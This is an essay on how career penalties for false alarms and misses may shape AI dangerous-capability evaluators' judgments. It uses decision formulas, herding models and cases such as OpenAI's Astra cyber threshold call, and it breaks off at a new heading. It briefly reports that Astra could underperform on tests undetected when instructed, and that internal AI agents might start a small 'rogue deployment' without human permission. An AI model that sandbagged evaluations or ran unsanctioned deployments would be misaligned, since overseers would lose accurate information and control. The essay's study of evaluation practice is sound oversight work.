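# Career penalties for false alarms and misses in AI dangerous-capability evaluation

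## Who makes the call and what counts as a wrong one

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone cause severe harm or cause it on its own. AI companies, government institutes and outside groups run these tests, mostly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. An evaluator is the person or organization that tests a model and judges the results. An evaluator can report a danger that is absent (a false alarm) or overlook one that is present (a miss), and may lose a job, a contract, a good reputation or access to the next model for either error. People in the field disagree about which error carries the heavier penalty and whether such penalties affect anyone's judgment. Nobody appears to have measured the penalties directly among AI evaluators, so people argue from individual episodes, incentives and comparisons with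 older professions.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, counts a model as dangerous only if it weakens an obstacle that a particular actor faces on a credible path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment barely helps an ordinary person, who has no centrifuges, but it may help a state that already has engineers and plants. Evaluators therefore try to compare what a novice, an expert or an organized group can do with and without the model.

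Companies act on evaluation results using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, written into a safety policy, at which stronger safeguards or limits apply. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the logic as an if-then commitment, under which a company must delay a model that has a certain capability unless certain protections are in place. A threshold call is the judgment that a model has, has not or may have crossed a capability threshold.

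### One call, from first tests to release

OpenAI made such a call in the summer of 2026, on the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only the goal. Models at High need strong safeguards before release, while those at Critical need them during development.

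In early August, internal tests at OpenAI and expert assessments showed a large jump in Astra's hacking ability. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations on further tests.

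OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company gathered over the next three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra may have memorized the answers from its training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine, and it went from ordinary user to full administrator on a hardened operating system. On September 1, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on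 September 3.

OpenAI says that after testers measure a model's capabilities, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, weighs the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The public notices on Astra use "we" for every judgment and don't name anyone who signed off, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whose career a wrong call would affect.

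Anthropic splits the work in much the same way. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts assess the risks and draft a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and a separate trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but their approval is required when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot veto the decision.

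Astra's history also shows that the threshold call is separate from the release decision. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time and released it two days later. The alarm led to changes in the safeguards and the timetable. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. In practice, an evaluator who raises an alarm inside a company is more likely to be asking for money and time than for a cancellation.

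### Whom the evaluators depend on

Evaluators differ in who employs them, who pays them and who lets them near the model.

| Evaluator | Employer | Payer | Source of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The company that built the model | The same company | Employment |
| Third-party, private | A nonprofit or a commercial firm | Donors or clients, sometimes AI companies | The company's permission |
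| Third-party, governmental | A state | Taxpayers | Usually the company's voluntary agreement |

Internal evaluators usually see the most, but they depend on one company for their salary, promotion and access. Management can also reorganize them. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, shortly before the Astra call. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

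OpenAI lists several kinds of work by private third parties: independent tests, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which specialists probe a model on tasks from their own field. The results often pass through the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside organizations gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that the company could reproduce them and compare them with its own. Such findings are evidence, but someone other than the outside evaluator decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

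Since the autumn of 2026, some third-party evaluators have worked inside AI companies. These embedded evaluators have access like an employee's, but another organization employs them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argued that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

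Government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, do not need funding from AI companies, but they do need access to the companies' models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as dependent on the voluntary cooperation of the companies that build the models.

### False alarms, misses and precautionary calls

A false alarm is a call that a model has crossed a threshold when it has not. A miss is a call that a model has not crossed the threshold when it has. Whether a call is wrong depends on the model's capabilities at the time, regardless of what anyone later did with it.

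A precautionary call is a weaker claim than an alarm. The evaluator treats the threshold as crossed because the evidence cannot rule out a crossing, as OpenAI did on August 7. If Astra had turned out to be well short of Critical, the August 7 statement would still have been true, and so not a false alarm, provided the evidence that week did leave the question open. To fault the statement, a critic would have to show that the existing test results already ruled out a crossing. The company would still have paused work and tightened controls, and a colleague whose project slipped by a month may not care whether the call was precautionary or a false alarm.

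Some company calls do not fit neatly into these definitions. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This was still a "not crossed" call, and it would be a miss if the model had in fact crossed the threshold, even though the company did some of the work that a crossing would have required.

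Whether a call was correct also depends on how the reader interprets the threshold. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and its published evidence on Astra covers a browser, a browser's JavaScript engine and an operating system. Two evaluators could accept every test result and still disagree about whether these count as "many", and so about whether the September 1 call was correct.

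Suppose a model can break into hardened systems, but nobody ever uses it to attack anything. The evaluator who raised the alarm was right about the model's capability. Critics may still remember the episode as a scare, because they are judging a prediction of harm that the evaluator never made. Harm requires an attacker with a motive and the resources the model doesn't provide, and it requires the safeguards to fail. If the alarm led the company to build those safeguards, the evaluator may be partly responsible for the lack of attacks. Critics can also wrongly blame an evaluator for a miss. A spy agency with its own expert hackers might do great damage with some help from a model well below the threshold, and the evaluator's judgment that the model had not crossed it would still be correct.

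Different tests of biological capability can support different conclusions. CSIS reports a study in which nonexperts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multistage work. An evaluator who raised an alarm based on the written protocols would look mistaken to someone who had read only the laboratory trial. Whether it was a false alarm depends on what the threshold covers. OpenAI's High level for biology refers to enabling novices to create a known threat, which gives the laboratory result more weight. However, a null result in one trial doesn't rule out a smaller effect and is weak evidence about later models.

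The most direct route to a miss is under-elicitation, in which a model has a dangerous ability but its testers fail to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and working steps, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. If a policy had set its threshold at 50%, the first team would have cleared a model that could score well above it.

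Ordinary mistakes can cause such gaps. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. The model can also cause errors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could underperform on tests without detection when instructed to do so. This is not evidence that Astra held back in the tests behind the September call.

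Even a careful tester can make this kind of miss. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. If the tools that unlock an ability were built after the call, one can say either that the evaluator missed something latent in the model or that the model with its new tools is a different system that needs a new call. Policies that assess a model together with its tools, as OpenAI's does for Critical cybersecurity, allow either interpretation.

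The third case is a precautionary call that nobody goes back to check. OpenAI's call of August 7 was checked within 25 days because the company kept testing, but often there is less reason to do so. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High. If nobody had ever established whether that model had the ability, the call would have gone down as neither right nor wrong. The safeguards would already have been running and paid for, and within months a stronger successor would have made the answer useless to anyone able to pay for it.

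These cases also explain why both errors can stay hidden for years. One success by somebody who tries harder is enough to prove a miss, but the people who try hardest may be attackers, who don't want to publish, and researchers tend to move on to newer models. A false alarm is even harder to expose, because repeated failure to find an ability does not prove its absence. An alarm loses its support if the original result turns out to be flawed, for instance because the model had memorized the answers or the test was much easier than the real task. Even then, a critic can usually show only that the evidence was weak. Proving the alarm false would require something close to certifying that the system is safe, and the UK AI Security Institute has described the science as too young for outside tests to do that.

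### What an evaluator can lose

A career penalty is a loss of job, promotion, access, funding, future work or standing that results from a call. Which of these matters most depends on the evaluator's position. An employee can lose their job, or keep it but be passed over for promotion or replaced as the person running the next evaluation. A private outside group can lose a contract, a donor or early access to the next model. A government institute can lose budget, political backing or the companies' cooperation. All of them can lose standing with their peers.

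Damage to an evaluator's reputation counts as a penalty for a call only if it is linked to a particular finding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on third-party evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Those attacks may hurt the evaluators, but they fall outside the definition because they concern the evaluators' associations.

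An evaluator can be penalized for being wrong, through a false alarm or a miss, or for reporting an unwelcome finding, whether or not it was correct. A penalty for being wrong has to wait until someone discovers the truth, which may take years or never happen, while a penalty for bad news can come as soon as the evaluator reports it.

Whether a finding is unwelcome depends on who receives it. A company with a launch date doesn't want an alarm, but a clean result may be awkward for a donor who supports a group because it warns of AI danger, or for a minister who has staked a policy on that danger. Evaluators have written their own protections mainly with companies in mind. For example, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rejects any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds. Such a rule removes one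 penalty for bad news but doesn't protect evaluators from the loss of standing that may follow an honest mistake.

It is hard to tell from a single case whether a company is penalizing evaluators for being wrong or for bringing bad news. If it drops an outside group after an alarm that later looks mistaken, it can cite the error, and the group can reply that the company disliked the message. A better test is to look at how the same company treats evaluators whose alarms prove correct. If they also lose access or promotion, the penalty is for bad news. It looks more like a penalty for being wrong if only evaluators who raised mistaken alarms are penalized. This comparison requires alarms that have been confirmed as correct or mistaken, and there are few of them.

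## How penalties change the evidence an evaluator needs before raising an alarm

Test results rarely settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so evaluators have to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory describes this decision with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a test separates dangerous models from safe ones. The alarm cutoff is how probable a crossing must be before the evaluator raises an alarm. A career penalty can move the cutoff even if the test stays the same.

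*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, a disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In its example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who lowers the cutoff will catch more glaucoma but also wrongly diagnose more healthy people. In the paper's breast cancer example, radiologists who act at a 2% probability of cancer instead of 5% find 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but they also flag 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20.

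The test scores of dangerous and safe AI models also overlap. A dangerous model can score low because its testers failed to bring out its abilities, and a safe one can score high because it memorized the answers. Two equally skilled evaluators can make opposite calls on the same score because one requires more evidence before raising an alarm.

### Deriving the cutoff

Suppose an evaluator has finished testing and thinks there is a probability p that the model has crossed the threshold. Let f be what a false alarm would cost the evaluator on average, and m what a miss would cost. An alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so raising it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × f. Clearing the model has an expected cost of p × m. The two costs are equal when

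p = f / (f + m)

and this is the evaluator's cutoff. At higher probabilities an alarm is the cheaper choice, and at lower ones it is cheaper to clear the model.

Medical statisticians use the same formula in reverse to work out how a patient weighs the two errors. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) describe a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This cutoff implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. Only the ratio matters, so doubling the harm he assigns to each error would not change his cutoff.

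For an evaluator, f and m are each the penalty for an error multiplied by the chance that someone discovers it. Suppose a miss does society 20 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Society is then better off with an alarm whenever the probability of a crossing is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Suppose also that the evaluator's penalty is 4 for a discovered false alarm and 10 for a discovered miss. If half of false alarms are discovered but only one in ten misses is, f is 2 and m is 1. The evaluator's cutoff is therefore 2/3, or 67%, even though the penalty for a discovered miss is two and a half times the penalty for a discovered false alarm.

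If the penalties stay the same but false alarms come to light 5% of the time and misses 90% of the time, f falls to 0.2 and m rises to 9. The cutoff drops to 2.2%, less than half of society's. Someone who knows how harshly a company treats each kind of error, but not how often it discovers each kind, can't tell whether its evaluators will raise too many alarms or too few.

So far, a correct alarm has carried no penalty for the evaluator. Suppose it carries a penalty B, perhaps because the launch slips and colleagues resent it. (Any resentment of a mistaken alarm is already part of f.) The expected penalty for an alarm is now (1 − p) × f + p × B, and the cutoff becomes f/(f + m − B). If B is 0.5, the 67% cutoff rises to 80%. Once B reaches m, which is only 1 in this case, the evaluator won't raise an alarm unless certain of the danger. If B is larger than m, even a certain evaluator does better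 to keep quiet. Where misses usually come to light, a B of 0.5 has almost no effect, raising the cutoff from 2.2% to 2.3%.

The effect on safety depends on the test as well as the cutoff. Suppose scores on a test follow a bell curve, dangerous models score two standard deviations higher on average than safe ones, and one in ten of the models tested is dangerous. The table shows what evaluators with each cutoff would do and how much their errors would harm society per 100 models.

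| Case | Cutoff | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator bears society's costs | 4.8% | 92% | 27% | 41 |
| Misses rarely come to light | 67% | 33% | 0.7% | 135 |
| The same, with B at 0.5 | 80% | 21% | 0.3% | 157 |
| Misses usually come to light | 2.2% | 96% | 42% | 45 |

In this example, the jumpy evaluator does only slightly more harm to society than the ideal one, while the reluctant evaluator does more than three times as much. That result follows from the assumption that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people stop listening to an evaluator who flags 42% of safe models.

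### Whether an error comes to light

The chance that an evaluator's mistake is discovered depends largely on what the company does next. If it responds to an alarm with weeks of further testing, as OpenAI did with Astra, there is a fair chance of discovering that the alarm was false. If it shelves the model, nobody may ever learn whether the alarm was right. A cleared model goes out to users, some of whom will push it harder than the testers did, but those who find a dangerous capability may not tell anyone.

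*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an adviser who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The employer always follows safe advice and learns nothing about the adviser from it, so only risky advice can improve or damage the adviser's reputation. The adviser's cutoff for recommending the risky option is the loss from a visible failure, divided by the sum of that loss, the gain from a visible success and any bonus for success. This has the same form as f/(f + m), with the reward for being right in place of the penalty for a miss. Rewarding correct alarms should therefore lower an evaluator's cutoff. In the invented case above, a reward worth 1 would lower it from 67% to 50%.

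In this model, the risky call for an AI evaluator is the one somebody will check. Raising an alarm is therefore risky if the company retests after every alarm. If the company instead shelves every AI system that sets off an alarm, clearing a system is the risky call, and a cautious evaluator would raise alarms to protect their reputation.

As Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, evaluations rarely give rigorous evidence that a model can't do something, so few alarms can be proved false. To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 independent attempts with no successes, and even that covers only the methods the tester tried. Colleagues can still decide on much weaker evidence that an alarm was mistaken, and their opinion is what affects the evaluator's career. The discovery rate in the formula is therefore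 the chance that people come to believe there was an error, and an evaluator may be penalized for a correct alarm that others believe was false.

Careful follow-up tests could discourage evaluators from raising alarms by removing the excuse that the original tests were crude. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) describe a similar effect in *Endogenous Vindication*, where an expert must certify a project before a client can carry it out. If the client puts in little effort, the expert can blame a failure on poor execution. When the work becomes easier, the client puts in more effort and that excuse weakens. The expert may then stop certifying projects altogether, even though each one would be more likely to succeed.

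An evaluator may also never be penalized for a miss that surfaces three years later, after they have moved to another employer. They can reasonably treat such a miss as if nobody had discovered it.

A precautionary call can lower the cutoff because it is harder to prove wrong. If the evaluator in the first case says only that the evidence can't rule out a crossing, critics might fault that statement 5% of the time instead of half the time. This would reduce f from 2 to 0.2 and the cutoff from 67% to 17%. But people may still be annoyed by the delay. If their annoyance adds a penalty of 0.5 for the evaluator whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, the cutoff rises to 58%.

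### Following the first evaluator

Evaluators often know what other evaluators have concluded. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another's investment decisions and ignore what they privately know, a behavior known as reputational herding. In their model, some managers are skilled and others are not, and even the managers don't know which they are. Skilled managers tend to receive the same information, so two managers who disagree both look less skilled. The second manager can avoid this by agreeing with the first.

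Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required skilled managers to make correlated errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that it generally arises without this correlation. Their argument also applies to AI evaluation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model is safe, and two evaluators run independent tests that are each right 70% of the time. The first evaluator's test points to safety, and they report this honestly, which raises the chance that the model is safe to 78%. The second evaluator sees this report, but their own test points to danger, which brings the chance back down to 60%. If the second evaluator's reputation depends only on being right, they will also clear the model, because it is still more likely to be safe than dangerous.

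Outsiders now see two clearances, but the second gives them no information, because the second evaluator would have cleared the model whatever the test showed. A third evaluator faces the same choice and does the same. Yet someone who had seen both test results would put the chance of danger at 40%, more than eight times the cutoff society would choose in the earlier example.

The order of the reports matters here. If the first evaluator had reported danger, the chance of danger would have risen to 61%. A second evaluator whose test pointed to safety would have put it back at 40% and reported safety. When people initially think a model is probably safe, one clearance can keep later evaluators from reporting what their own tests show, but one alarm does not.

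Evaluators who share benchmarks, tools and training are likely to make similar errors, which adds the herding pressure that Scharfstein and Stein described. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a newer model with a test on stock analysts, likewise predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated. It also predicts less herding by experts with strong reputations, because a good reputation softens the damage if they are wrong. By contrast, *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* predicts that prominent experts need stronger evidence before giving risky advice if a visible failure hurts them more than a success helps them. It is therefore unclear from theory whether a famous evaluator would be more or less willing to raise an alarm alone.

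### Layers of sign-off

Inside a company, an alarm may have to pass several people before it becomes the company's position. Suppose three reviewers must all approve it, and each independently approves 80% of correct alarms and 40% of false ones. Together they would let through 51% of correct alarms and 6% of false ones. If the evaluator in the table who bears society's costs had to report through these reviewers, the company would act on 47% of dangerous models instead of 92%. False alarms would almost disappear, but the cost to society would rise from 41 to about 108.

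When reviewers all read the same report, their judgments aren't independent, and the person with the highest cutoff decides. If the evaluator would act at 5%, a manager at 20% and an executive at 67%, the company will act at 67%. An evaluator who knows this has little reason to send up a report at 30%, particularly if colleagues resent the attempt. The executive may therefore never learn of the concern.

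The effect reverses if a clearance needs every signature, or if any one person can raise the alarm. Three independent evaluators who would each flag only 33% of dangerous models would together flag 70%, while the share of safe models flagged would rise from 0.7% to about 2%. At OpenAI, the leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so the leadership's cutoff determines the outcome.

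The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) summarizes 2007 work by Visser and Swank, who proved that committee members who care about their reputations will hide disagreement from outsiders, and that their concern for reputation may distort the decision itself. A united front protects individual members from blame, but it also prevents outsiders from crediting the member who was right.

### Late alarms

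An alarm that comes too late can do as much damage as a miss. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modeled how long tests take to reveal that AI systems have crossed a danger threshold. Their model scores danger from 0 to 10 and assigns a detection rate to the tests at each level. The evaluators' estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the detection rate is k at every level, tests miss a system x units past the threshold with probability e^(−kx). At a rate of 0.5, which reproduces the results of their weaker testing program, tests miss 61% of systems one unit past the threshold and 14% of those four units past it.

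Bova and colleagues set the danger threshold at level 5 and let danger rise by one level with each step of AI progress. Their stronger testing program, which has four times the detection rate of the weaker one, detects the crossing half a step late on average. The weaker program detects it 1.5 steps late and has a just under 10% chance of never detecting it. If evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing completely is about 10% for the stronger program and 40% for the weaker one. If the threshold itself lies above the level where tests become scarce, that chance is over 80% for both.

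The model contains no career penalties and assumes that tests never give false positives, so all these delays come from weak tests. But if a reluctant evaluator in the stronger program dismissed three out of four detections at random, the program's effective detection rate would fall to that of the weaker program, and the average delay would triple. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing. They describe people who dismiss early warnings as false positives, often under a tight deadline, and then put more effort into justifying the dismissal. New tests designed to support the dismissal can also distort later estimates.

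An alarm can come late even when nobody fears a penalty. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated evaluators with tight budgets who drop the hardest tasks first. When they scored models by a weighted success rate, they detected the threshold crossing late or not at all. The delay did not appear when they used METR's method, which estimates a model's ability from how its success rate changes with task difficulty.

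### What the formula leaves out

The penalties and discovery rates in these examples are guesses, and the cutoff depends heavily on them. If three in ten misses were discovered instead of one in ten, the 67% cutoff would fall to 40%. It is also hard to work backwards from an evaluator's record to the penalties, as Vickers and colleagues do with the biopsy patient, because that would require knowing what probability the evaluator had in mind at each call.

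An evaluator can influence both sensitivity and the cutoff for raising an alarm, which signal detection theory treats as separate. Someone who dreads finding a danger may stop after the first round of tests, or not ask for the extra week that would reveal a hidden ability. The evaluator can then honestly report a low probability that the model has crossed the danger threshold. Because the penalty has affected the evidence itself, an outsider who checks only whether the call matches the test results will see nothing wrong.

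Evaluators have motives besides their careers. The expert in *Endogenous Vindication* cares about the client's welfare as well as future income, and many people who test AI models for dangers presumably care about preventing harm. In the invented case, if the evaluator with the 67% cutoff feels a tenth of society's losses as a personal loss, the cutoff drops to 41%, and if the evaluator feels half of them, it drops to 19%.

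Better tests can reduce both kinds of error without any change in penalties. Suppose dangerous models scored three standard deviations higher than safe ones instead of two. An evaluator with society's cutoff would miss 4% of dangerous models instead of 8%, and would flag 11% of safe ones instead of 27%. The evaluator with the 67% cutoff would catch 70% of dangerous models instead of 33%, with slightly fewer false alarms, and the harm to society would fall from 135 to 60. That is still worse than the 41 that an evaluator with society's cutoff achieved using the old test.

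## Two opposed views of which error costs an evaluator more

People who write about AI evaluation disagree about whether evaluators' incentives lead them to raise too few alarms or too many. Some expect too few, because an evaluator who delays a launch over a nonexistent danger will suffer more than one who misses a real danger. Others expect too many, because a missed catastrophe would end an evaluator's career, while alarms bring attention and money. Few people on either side discuss career penalties directly. They mostly write about deadlines, shareholdings, donors and publicity, and readers have to infer how these affect an individual's judgment.

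### Why false alarms might cost more

An alarm immediately costs the company money and delays the launch, and the people waiting for the launch usually know whose tests are responsible. A miss causes no expense or delay on launch day, and it may not be discovered while the evaluator still works there.

When a miss does come to light, many people share the blame. A safety committee reviewed the evaluator's report, an executive approved the release, other engineers built the safeguards that failed, and an attacker did the harm. It is also hard to show that another week of testing would have revealed the danger. But if only one team asked for a needless delay, that team takes all the blame.

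This reasoning is based on how companies generally work. Its supporters can also point to disagreements over what outside testers may publish and to OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff, although the reasons for those dismissals are disputed.

Outside evaluators can lose access to the models they test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share their unreleased models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this was also why testing periods were short and access was restricted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. It calls for standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. If companies can shop around, an evaluator known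 for raising alarms may lose work to a more lenient competitor, even if every alarm was correct.

### Evaluators who own shares

Internal evaluators may own part of the company whose models they judge, because AI companies pay staff partly in equity. An employee who expects to sell shares soon has a reason to dislike a delay. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly preparing an offering at more than $1 trillion.

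An evaluator who owns equity can also lose money from a miss, so equity can favor either raising an alarm or keeping quiet, depending on the size and probability of the losses. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million in shares. An alarm would delay a launch and lower the share price by 0.5%, which costs the evaluator $10,000 whether or not the alarm is correct. A disaster traced to the model would lower the price by 30%, which costs $600,000. If one in 20 misses leads to such a disaster before the evaluator sells, clearing a dangerous model has an expected cost of $30,000. The evaluator would then lose less on average by raising an alarm whenever the probability of danger is above one in three. If only one in 100 misses leads to a disaster, the expected cost falls to $6,000, and the evaluator would lose less on average by keeping quiet, even when certain of the danger.

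These figures are invented, and companies don't normally disclose what individual evaluators own. But the example shows that equity makes an evaluator care about harm to the company and not to everyone else. The date of a share sale also matters, because someone who can sell next month will be less worried about a disaster next year.

Some Anthropic employees who own equity say that their friends and colleagues influence their judgment far more than their shares do. Some have pledged part of their equity to charity. A pledge reduces the employee's personal gain, but someone who cares about the charity still has a reason to want the share price to rise. People are also poor judges of their own biases, so an evaluator's sincere report that money doesn't affect their judgment is weak evidence.

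### How much time evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months in 2023, while testers had only days for the new o3 model. People involved said that the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

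The Financial Times account also included two technical complaints. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by fine-tuning its models, or training them further on specialized data, to see what dangerous abilities emerge, but it had done this only with older, weaker models. It had also tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, and then released later versions. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models.

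Testing periods have since varied considerably. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the periods that companies and outside evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its results.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
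| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. METR had access to GPT-5 for about that long before its release, but the other periods in the table are shorter. Companies don't disclose the testing time for many models, so these six may not be typical. Still, they suggest that the problem the Financial Times reported was not temporary or limited to one company. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days to test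 models, when they had once had weeks. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

The US government has scaled back its plans to test advanced AI models. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, an October 2026 article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a letter from the US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, who wrote that in May a White House office had drafted a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of advanced models. The government made the scheme voluntary after Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. It later cut the testing window from 90 days to 30, reportedly after the heads of Meta and xAI complained to President Trump.

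Short testing periods cause misses even if nobody fears a penalty, so they are only indirect evidence that false alarms hurt evaluators' careers more than misses do. They do show how much companies value their launch dates, and so how unwelcome a delay would be. They also make a miss less damaging to an evaluator's reputation, because someone who had three working days can blame the schedule.

An evaluator who is short of time can also decline to give a judgment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Apollo thereby avoided the risk of a false alarm or a miss, but left Anthropic and the public without its assessment.

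### Why misses might cost more, or alarms might pay

If an evaluator clears a model and someone then uses it to kill thousands of people, investigators and journalists would want to know who tested it, and the evaluator might never work in the field again. A false alarm that delays a product by three weeks seems trivial by comparison. An evaluator who thinks this way would raise an alarm at a fairly low probability of danger.

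An evaluator who misses a dangerous capability can lose only one career, so the penalty is about the same whether the model helps to kill a hundred people or a million. Even a ruinous penalty can therefore be small next to the harm to society. The penalty also matters to the evaluator only if they think that such a disaster is likely and that people would trace it back to the test.

A different argument for the same conclusion comes from Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model. Leicht argues that evaluators have an incentive to find dramatic capabilities because such findings do well in the press and on social media. Readers give little attention to how often a model does something alarming, so "the headline is almost as good with 1% as with 50%". Companies can gain too, because a report that a model can scheme or hack also suggests that it is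 powerful. A company can encourage such findings through the access it grants and the results it features at launch.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how much attention a warning can attract. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his post about it drew more than 100 million views within days and united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. But Coxon had worked on pre-training, not evaluation, and he gave up his job to speak out, so his case is poor evidence that evaluators can benefit from raising alarms while keeping their jobs.

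According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. During that time, METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Donors may have been responding to the alarming half of this finding, to METR's unusual access, or to growing interest in AI safety, and the total alone doesn't show which.

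### Shared donors and shared expectations

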